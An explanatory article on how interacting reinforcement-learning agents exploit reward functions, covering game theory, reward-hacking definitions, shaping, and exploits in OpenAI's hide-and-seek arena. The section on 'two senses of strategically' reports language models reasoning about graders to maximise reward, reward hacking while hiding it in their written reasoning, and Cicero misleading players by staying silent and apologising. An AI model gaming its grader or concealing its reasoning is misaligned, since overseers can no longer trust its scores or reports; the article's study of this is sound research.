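# How interacting reinforcement-learning agents learn to exploit their reward functions

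## What it means for learning agents to exploit a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. Agents trained this way have played Go and poker at a superhuman level, controlled plasma in fusion reactors and written code. Often several agents learn in the same environment as opponents, teammates or rivals for the same resources, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Such groups often find ways of collecting reward that their designers neither planned nor wanted.

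### One learner, then several

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, set it out, the model has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that gives the expected reward for taking an action in a state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

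r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step. A well-known algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step it blends the old estimate with the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has reached, a′ ranges over the actions open to it there, and α sets how fast it learns. The designer's purpose affects this formula only through the reward r. If a loop of pointless moves yields more reward than the task does, the estimates for those moves rise and the agent ends up repeating them.

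This model cannot represent a second learner. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that it treats any other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using Markov games, a model from game theory, instead. A Markov game has states and transitions like the single-agent model, but each agent has its own set of actions and reward function. The next state and each agent's reward, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), depend on the current state and all the agents' actions.

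Du and colleagues distinguish three reward arrangements. Rewards are opposed when they sum to zero, so that one agent's gain is another's loss, as in chess. They are shared when every agent receives the same number, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. They are mixed when each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash, like those of crews fishing the same lake. A football match combines shared rewards within each team and opposed rewards between teams. The arrangement also affects what is likely to go wrong. When rewards are shared, agents cannot tell from the team score alone whose action earned it. Mixed rewards can create social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

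An agent's task changes as the other agents learn, because they are part of its environment. A policy can therefore perform worse without changing. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock beats an opponent that always plays scissors, but loses once that opponent learns to play paper. Littman measured this effect in a football game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one policy by Q-learning against an opponent that moved at random, and another against a second Q-learner. Both won more than 99% of their games against a random player. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, and neither policy scored. Q-learning produces predictable play, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Policies from minimax-Q, Littman's variant that prepares for the worst possible opponent and can choose its moves at random, still won 35% and 37.5% of games against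 their own challengers.

### Reward hacking

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the reward function stands in for the intended objective. Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving that objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

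Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the formula used in training the proxy reward and the measure the designer cares about the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, this condition can hold only when one of the two rewards is constant and so carries no information about the task.

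The theorem shows that almost every reward function could be hacked, but it does not show that training will find the hack. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related objection, that calling a proxy hackable does not settle whether the trained policy is beneficial, harmful or disastrous. A threshold for failure is also needed, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets it at the performance of a baseline policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is shorter total commuting time, and a controller is reward hacking if total commuting time is longer than under typical human driving.

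Judging whether several agents are exploiting their rewards also requires knowing what the designer wanted from the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures on this basis into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where the designer wants competition. A seller that keeps its price high because its rivals do the same is correctly maximising its own reward, so the failure is visible only at the level of the market.

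### What there is to exploit

Agents can exploit a flaw in the reward formula, a flaw in the rules or physics of the environment, or the behaviour of other agents.

Flaws in the formula often come from shaping rewards, the extra points that designers add for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that the circling boat's points for targets changed which policy was best. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reports a similar case from a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack. Agents commonly train on the game score because success at the ultimate goal, retrieving an amulet and escaping with it, is too rare to give a usable signal. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monster after monster. In the war game StarCraft II, teams of agents have similarly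 let enemy shields grow back to damage them again.

Agents can exploit flaws in their environment even when the reward formula is sound. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, a trick that fails in the real game. In simulated hide-and-seek, agents have ridden on top of boxes to reach their opponents' shelter, using a quirk in how the simulator let them move.

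When an agent interacts with others, it can exploit their behaviour. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this weakness is unavoidable, because an agent that deals with others needs some model of them, if only an implicit one, and every such model is a simplification. He illustrates this with Texas Hold'em, where two players face about 2.8 trillion possible situations even without betting, and three players face more than a thousand times as many. Betting makes the game far more complex, because each bet reveals information and may also be a deception. A player with a strong hand can bet low to lure the others into committing more money, which works only because they read low bets as weakness. Manheim also cites the energy company Enron, which legally manipulated electricity prices by planning around the known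 rules of an automated market.

Agents can also harm each other's results without any agent exploiting another. In one of Manheim's toy models, a metric rises with the true goal up to a threshold *a*, beyond which the goal gets worse as the metric rises. Each agent can raise the metric by less than *a*, so none could cause the failure alone, but together they raise it by more than *a*, and further optimisation then harms the goals they were pursuing.

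These targets overlap. Dharna and colleagues call the line between reward and environment "fuzzy" because the two together specify the task. For example, either a different scoring rule or a different layout of the game's targets might have kept the CoastRunners boat on course. When one model grades another's work, fooling the grader exploits both another agent and the reward formula. For this reason, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts evaluators in a separate class from surface features, such as length, and from tools and tests.

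Opponents create a further difficulty, because beating them by surprise may be exactly what the designer asked for. Libratus, which defeated leading poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. The bets baffled its opponents, and many professionals have since adopted the tactic. Diplodocus, an agent Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages, once signalled friendship to an expert player through moves with no tactical use, waited until he lowered his guard, and attacked. This was good play, because Diplomacy permits betrayal.

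Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game with conversation, is a harder case. Meta trained it not to announce false plans. According to an expert who worked on the project, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, Cicero instead stopped writing to players it was about to harm, and afterwards it often began by apologizing for not having seen their message in time. Whether that was an exploit depends on what Meta wanted. It was an exploit if Meta wanted an agent that does not mislead people, but not if Meta only wanted one that never states a false plan. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the evaluator's intent to decide whether an AI model has cheated on a test, regardless of what the model may have understood. The same standard works for agents in games and markets if someone can say what the intent was.

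### Two senses of "strategically"

Researchers often describe these agents as behaving strategically. They may mean only that training selected a behaviour because it earned reward. The boat in the lagoon needed no concept of reward for that, since the learning algorithm made highly rewarded moves more frequent. Or they may mean that the agent reasons explicitly about how it is scored and chooses its actions accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for a policy that represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

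The two can look identical from the outside. Only language-model agents, whose policy is a large language model acting through text and software tools, leave readable evidence of explicit reasoning, because they write out their thinking before they act. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model remarked that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one transcript, it considered what to tell a safety board "to maximize final reward".

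This evidence is incomplete. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, reasoning about scoring or oversight appeared in 54.9% of transcripts late in that training, but in 2.7% for the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped such reasoning or stopped writing it down. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that models learned to reward hack even when prompts prohibited it, and that their written reasoning often hid or disguised this.

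Højmark and colleagues therefore tested behaviour directly. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one version the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were swapped. This opposition matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might infer that its users wanted the same. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the version in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on the other. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. These results are good evidence that the model's behaviour had come to depend on its beliefs about the grader. No comparable evidence exists for the agents in simulated games, so they can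 safely be called strategic only in the sense that training selected behaviour that earned reward.

### What "emergent" claims

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that writers on AI call any ability "emergent" if it appears suddenly or if nobody explicitly trained it. They argue that in complexity science, the term requires a new and simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water without following each molecule.

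Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a definition better suited to groups of agents. Let F be a test of whether behaviour meets a specification, and let π₁ to πₙ be the agents' policies. A property is emergent when

F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

that is, when testing the group gives a different answer from testing the agents one by one. In one of their simulations two agents must each reach a target on the far side of a narrow gap, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for the target. Each learned its route separately. Both routes were sensible for an agent alone, but both ran through the same gap, and performance dropped noticeably when the agents shared the space.

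An exploit is emergent in this sense if it arose from the agents' interaction and nobody wrote it into them, even if somebody predicted it. The term does not imply that the group has a goal of its own, a possibility that Hammond and colleagues treat as a separate risk called "emergent agency".

### Questions to ask of the evidence

Judging whether a behaviour was unintended requires some record of what the designers wanted, preferably from before they saw the result, because almost any odd tactic can look like either a failure or a brilliant solution in hindsight.

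An agent can hack its reward with no other learner present, as the CoastRunners agent did, so finding a hack in a group of agents does not show that their interaction caused it. Researchers can test for this by comparing the result with that of an agent that trains alone, or among others whose policies stay fixed.

A single training run can mislead, so it also matters whether the behaviour recurred when the researchers repeated the training. Littman's two Q-learning policies did equally well against a random opponent, but won 76.3% and 26.1% of their games against a hand-written one. He attributed the stronger result to luck.

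Finally, whether an exploit carries over to other settings depends partly on its cause. Fixing a simulator bug removes the exploits that depend on it, but an exploit that depends on the incentives may recur wherever those incentives are present. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the narrow range of tasks they tested.

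## What theory predicts when several agents optimise rewards

If an exploit comes from the agents' incentives, researchers can often predict it mathematically before training any agents. The main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. When learning agents' policies stop changing, they are usually near an equilibrium, because anywhere else at least one agent could still raise its reward. An equilibrium can still be bad for every agent.

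### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In this version, each agent receives 1 point regardless, and cooperating costs an agent 1 point but gives the other agent 3. Agent 1's rewards are then:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3 | 0 |
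| Agent 1 defects | 4 | 1 |

Agent 1 gets 1 point more by defecting, whatever agent 2 does. The same holds for agent 2, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although each agent would get three times as many points if both cooperated.

Learning leads to the same place. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Their expected rewards are

J₁ = 1 − p + 3q

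J₂ = 1 − q + 3p

A gradient learner repeatedly shifts its policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward. Agent 1 controls only p, and J₁ falls by 1 for every unit increase in p, whatever q is. So agent 1 lowers p, and agent 2 lowers q for the same reason.

If both agents start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, each expects 2.8 points. Each step changes an agent's probability by 0.1. Agent 1's move to 0.8 raises its expected reward by 0.1, but agent 2's identical move lowers it by 0.3, so both now expect 2.6. After the next step they expect 2.4, and after nine steps both always defect and earn 1 each. Both rewards fall at every step, even though each agent moves in the direction that improves its own reward.

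Each reward function correctly measures what its own agent gains and loses, but agent 1's reward leaves out the 3 points its cooperation gives agent 2. The group's total, J₁ + J₂ = 2 + 2p + 2q, rises with each agent's probability of cooperating, so agents trained on the total would learn to cooperate. Real learners estimate these slopes from samples of play, which makes their paths noisier but doesn't change the average direction.

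The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that agents sharing a resource such as a fishery keep taking more as long as the benefit to each exceeds its own share of the loss from depletion. Suppose ten crews fish a lake, and an extra catch worth 1 to the crew that takes it destroys future catches worth 5. That crew bears only a tenth of that loss, or 0.5, so it takes the fish. One crew holding back cannot save the lake, so any remedy has to change the behaviour of many crews at once.

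### When the same agents meet again

The prediction changes if the agents play repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. With discount factor γ, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 4 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more. At γ = 0.9 the two values are 30 and 13, so the later losses from punishment are much larger than the one-off gain from defecting.

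Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published it. If the agents care enough about the future, any pattern of play can be sustained by some equilibrium, provided it gives each agent more, on average, than that agent could secure if all the others tried to hold its reward down. This works because the others can punish any agent that departs from the pattern.

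The theorem allows many outcomes besides fair cooperation. In the game above, the agents could repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice and then agent 1 alone defects. Agent 1 would average 3.33 points and agent 2 only 2, which is still more than the 1 point agent 2 would get under punishment. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Punishment can also sustain outcomes that the designer set out to prevent. If the agents are sellers, "cooperate" means charging a high price, "defect" means undercutting the rival, and the punishment is a price war. The same calculation then supports price-fixing, which experiments with pricing algorithms have tested directly.

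The folk theorem describes which outcomes can last, but it doesn't predict which ones agents will learn. The gradient learners above could not learn to punish because each policy was a single probability, with no memory of earlier rounds. Even agents with memory have no reason to start cooperating with a partner that always defects. Learning-aware agents, which account for how their actions change what others learn, are one attempt to solve this problem. More generally, Du and colleagues attribute social dilemmas in games with mixed rewards to the many equilibria that are worse than the best outcome.

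### Bonuses that agents cannot farm

Shaping rewards create a further risk. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) compares them to the treats used to teach a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for approaching the slippers, and so on. The trainer can stop giving the early treats as the dog improves, but a fixed reward formula keeps rewarding the early steps.

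Parr describes a football robot that was supposed to score goals and also earned a bonus for getting the ball. It learned to "vibrate" beside the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score. Suppose a goal earns 10 points and ends the game, each touch earns 1 point, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that touches the ball on every second step forever collects a discounted total of about 50 points, five times as much as it would get for scoring. Parr's other example is a cyclist that earns points for staying balanced on the way to a destination. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

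A smaller bonus might work, but the right size is hard to find. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell offered a more reliable solution called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 10 beside the ball and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Moving next to the ball gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving away again gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the loop's total is zero. Staying beside the ball forever also gives a total of zero, because each step there gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −9.

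The same cancellation happens on every path, because each state's potential is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. In a run that never ends, only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, remains. The agent cannot influence that amount, so the bonus does not change the ranking of its policies. If runs end, the final states need a potential of zero for the same result to hold. Parr adds that this form is necessary as well as sufficient, because any other kind of shaping reward changes the best policy in some environment.

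A badly chosen potential can slow a single agent down by making it explore in the wrong places, but the best policy stays the same. For several agents, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, however many agents are shaped. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping shifts all of one agent's possible total rewards by the same constant, so its best responses stay the same. But shaping also changes what each agent tries early on, and therefore what the others experience, so the group may reach a different equilibrium, which can leave it permanently worse off.

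Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch both agents choose between two actions, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. They ran each version 100 times with Q-learning agents:

| Bonus | Result |
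|---|---|
| None | Agents learned to match in 72% of cases |
| Potential highest for matching | Agents learned to match in 100% of cases |
| Potential highest for mismatching | Agents never learned to match and settled on the safe branch |
| Ordinary bonus for mismatching | Agents learned to mismatch |

The misleading potential could not make mismatching an equilibrium. It probably led the agents into mismatches early on, which made the risky branch look worse to the first agent than it was. The ordinary bonus changed the equilibria. It gave 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch, so mismatching brought a total reward of 30 after the penalty, compared with 20 for matching.

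Potential-based bonuses preserve every equilibrium, including the bad ones. They cannot make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but they can help in the repeated game, where cooperative equilibria already exist. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work on the repeated game in which a shaped agent led an unshaped partner to an outcome with higher average reward.

The proofs also assume that potentials stay fixed. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addresses the case where a designer changes them during training. The shaping rewards still cancel as long as the reward for leaving a state subtracts the potential that the state had when the agent arrived.

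### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

Potential-based shaping is safe for a single agent because the shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the original reward does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe without matching the true reward so closely. Their definition compares two reward functions across a set of available policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected totals that policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

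J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An unhackable proxy may fail to notice an improvement, but it never prefers the worse of two policies.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom at 1 each, and the kitchen at 0, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, though the owner prefers the latter.

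This safety can disappear if the robot can also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.5 under both the two-room proxy and the owner's reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy but 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, which makes it hackable even though neither reward has changed.

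The impossibility result for agents that may adopt any policy is a special case of a broader theorem. If the available policies include an open set, roughly a policy together with all small variations of it, then an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all the policies identically or include a reward that gives every policy the same total. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, so each reward defines a single direction of improvement in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change of policy improves one and worsens the other.

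The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It makes no assumption about how the environment works. The result still holds for just the policies that score well on the proxy, or just those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain small variations in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues argued that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy can rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, and none of these gives a useful proxy that differs from the true reward. The paper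 also extends the theory to agents that train inside an imperfect model of their environment, as the Doom agent did. It finds a similar impossibility result there, but no guarantee for finite sets.

Hackability is a strict test, as the researchers who defined it acknowledge. It counts cases in which a policy scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. Their example is a dishwashing robot, which is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a much narrower guarantee. It states conditions under which its repaired proxy does not misrank two policies, the best policy under that proxy and a reference policy.

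### What changes with a joint policy

Skalse and colleagues proved their theorem for one learner, and it does not apply directly to a group of agents that choose their actions independently. The theorem requires the set of possible policies to include every small variation of each policy, but independent agents cannot produce all of these variations in their joint policy. For example, two agents with two actions each can produce four action pairs. A single controller could assign any probabilities to those pairs, which takes three independent numbers, but agents that randomise separately have only two, one for each agent.

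The single-agent result on hackability still applies to each agent separately. If every other agent's policy stays fixed, the agent faces a single-agent problem. If its reward and the designer's objective then rank its policies differently, and neither is constant, the pair is hackable. Those policies are also available to the group, so considering joint policies does not remove the problem.

Other agents can also make a sound reward hackable. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom was safe for a lone robot that does not randomise. If a second robot always cleans the attic, cleaning it again achieves nothing, but the first robot still earns 1 for doing so and 0 for cleaning the kitchen, which would be useful. This problem arises without any change to the formula or the owner's wishes, and a designer who checked each robot alone would not have found it.

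When a single learner hacks its reward, the proxy reward typically keeps rising while the true reward falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, both agents' rewards fell throughout training, although each agent was optimising its own. A designer who watches only for suspiciously high rewards would miss that failure.

Recent theory has extended these ideas to one learner with several rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied language models that earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable extra, such as brevity. Their model compares two kinds of response. A short guess always earns the brevity point and is correct, say, 10% of the time. A worked solution is correct 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time. Adding the two rewards gives the guess an average of 1.10 and the solution 1.01. Li and colleagues proved that under these conditions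 an idealised version of a common training algorithm converges on guessing, even if the model is initially more likely to give a worked solution.

Both rewards measure something the designer wants, and the failure comes from adding them. It also appeared in real training, where a model trained on the sum answered 1 when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The correct answer is 4. The proposed fix rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. In one experiment, it raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22% to 58%. The result does not cover several agents, but a designer who adds individual bonuses to a team's score faces the same risk that agents will maximise the easier reward at the expense of the other. Work on language models that check one another has produced a different kind of guarantee, a proof about when checking honestly is to a model's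 advantage.

### Why competition can keep producing new strategies

So far the game has stayed the same while the agents learned. Leibo and colleagues argue that learning agents also create new problems for one another. In their example, a player alone places stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge, and then the player has nothing left to learn. With an opponent who also places stones, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied players for millennia.

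Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for the sequence of challenges that agents create for each other as they learn. When one agent finds a strategy that works, the other agent's current policy earns less, so its ordinary search for reward leads it to try new strategies. If it finds an effective response, the first agent faces a new problem in turn. Neither agent has to explore for its own sake, because the other's progress keeps changing which strategies earn reward. Leibo and colleagues were explaining innovation, but the argument applies equally to exploits. An agent may gain nothing from a simulator quirk until its opponent improves so much that exploiting the quirk is the only way to win.

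Cooperation can also produce a sequence like this. A group that overuses a resource can start punishing members who take too much. But punishing others lowers the punisher's own reward, so each member would rather leave it to someone else, and this creates a second social dilemma about who enforces the rule. Reputation systems may help with that, but they give agents a reason to inflate their reputations. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one social dilemma generally creates another.

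These sequences of challenges can stop or repeat. In a game with few strategies, the agents are expected to settle at an equilibrium, where the challenges stop. In rock-paper-scissors, agents that keep switching to the best reply cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, facing the same three problems forever.

Gradient learners can cycle as well, even when an equilibrium exists. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Let x and y be the amounts by which their probabilities of heads exceed one half. The first agent's expected reward is 4xy and the second's is −4xy, so a simultaneous learning step has the form

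x ← x + ay

y ← y − ax

where a is a small positive number. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + a² with each step. The agents circle the equilibrium and drift further away from it until their probabilities reach 0 or 1.

Forgetting can also reverse the progress of an autocurriculum. An agent that trains only against its newest opponent may forget how to beat older ones, so that abandoned strategies work again. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of past policies. Discarding a strategy is not always a setback, though. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play, rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later replaced some of them with its own variants, which top players now study.

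Leibo and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis. They doubt that autocurricula alone produce enough variety, and they think human inventions accumulate steadily because our long cultural memory keeps old solutions from being lost.

### What theory cannot predict

None of these results predicts which exploit will appear in a particular system. The folk theorem rules out few outcomes. The hackability theorem proves that a damaging change of policy exists but does not identify it, and training does not always reach it. In experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and others deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

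It is equally hard to predict when optimising a proxy will start to reduce the true reward. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The proxy would have looked sound in tests made before the collapse. Better optimisation can also change behaviour abruptly. In one case, an agent controlling a simulated running animal discovered a cartwheel that outperformed earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator.

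Even identical agents in an identical game can reach different outcomes, as Devlin and Kudenko's agents did without bonuses. Both outcomes were equilibria in theory, but the theory did not predict how often each would occur.

Experiments can find patterns that the theory does not predict. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text games designed so that reward hacking could be verified. Across most models and games, hacking became more common as the task became harder. When models could carry memories from one game to the next, those that started hacking tended to do it again. In two-player games, the hacking rate depended mainly on which model was playing, and changing the description of its opponent made little difference. An analysis of the game's rewards alone would not reveal this, because it treats any two agents with the same options and rewards as identical.

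## Contests in simulated physics: hide-and-seek, wrestling and football

Theory suggests that competing agents keep creating new problems for each other, but it does not predict which solutions they will find. To find out, researchers have had agents compete in simulated physical worlds, where a few simple objects allow many strategies and agents can also discover flaws in the simulator. In the best-known of these experiments, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

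### The hide-and-seek arena

The game ran in MuJoCo, a program that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. In each game, one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with two movable ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. The agents had simple round bodies. At each step, an agent could push itself in any direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see other agents and objects only if they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked its view.

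Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. At each step after that, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Agents earned no direct reward for using boxes, ramps or shelters, so they would learn to use them only if that helped them hide or seek.

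Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play. All the agents used the same neural network, which received each agent's team as an input, so each side always faced an opponent of similar skill. Giving each agent a separate network led to the same strategies but required more games. During training, a second network estimated future rewards from the full state of the game, including what was hidden from the agents. When this network received only what an agent could observe, training stalled at the third of the six stages described below.

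The agents' progress also depended on the scale of training. They played 132.3 million games over 34 hours to reach the fourth stage, and each learning update in that run used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 16,000 or fewer, the agents never reached the fourth stage.

### Six strategies in sequence

The agents began by moving at random. The seekers soon learned to chase and the hiders to run away. A fleeing hider is safe only while it stays out of view, so the hiders stood to gain from a better strategy than running.

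After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build a closed shelter during the preparation phase, before the seekers could move, by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Chasing now earned the seekers no reward, because they could neither see into the shelter nor unlock the boxes.

After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building, so that the seekers couldn't use them.

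The researchers expected the sequence to end there, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only useful tool. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. Because the seekers could now use any unlocked box to get in, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. This final stage came after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

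The number of games between stages varied widely. Locking the ramps took 10 million games, and box surfing took about 270 million more. One likely reason for the difference is that the hiders already knew how to move and lock objects, whereas surfing requires several steps in the right order and earns no reward until the last one.

The reward was a poor measure of this progress. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Larger teams divided the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers told the stages apart by tracking how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

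The sequence also depended on variety in the arena. All six stages still appeared with one hider and one seeker, so teamwork was not essential. When the walls were also removed, only two stages appeared, and the hider used boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters.

### Tools and loopholes

The agents built shelters, climbed ramps and locked ramps away, all of which used the objects as the researchers had hoped. Other strategies worked only because the simulation differed from the real world.

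The earliest exploit appeared before the arena had any boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This earned the maximum reward at every step. It depended on the designers' choice of an endless floor and a period in which the seekers could not follow. The designers responded by enclosing the arena with walls and adding a 10-point penalty for leaving it, which far outweighed the 1 point per step for staying hidden.

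The hiders also found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it out through the wall, where the seekers could not use it. This worked because the simulator, MuJoCo, lets colliding objects overlap slightly and then pushes them apart, so walls are not perfectly solid. Removing a ramp was more effective than locking it at the edge of the arena, because the seekers could still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box.

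Box surfing was possible because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and could do so even when off the ground. An agent standing on a box could grab the box, which attached the agent to it, then push itself forward and carry the box along. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because pulling on the crate pushes the person back with equal force.

Baker and colleagues left this rule in place, and the hiders countered surfing by locking the boxes. The paper counts surfing as one of the six stages that demonstrate growing complexity, but also lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the seekers did invent a new use for a box but could do so only because of an error in the simulated physics.

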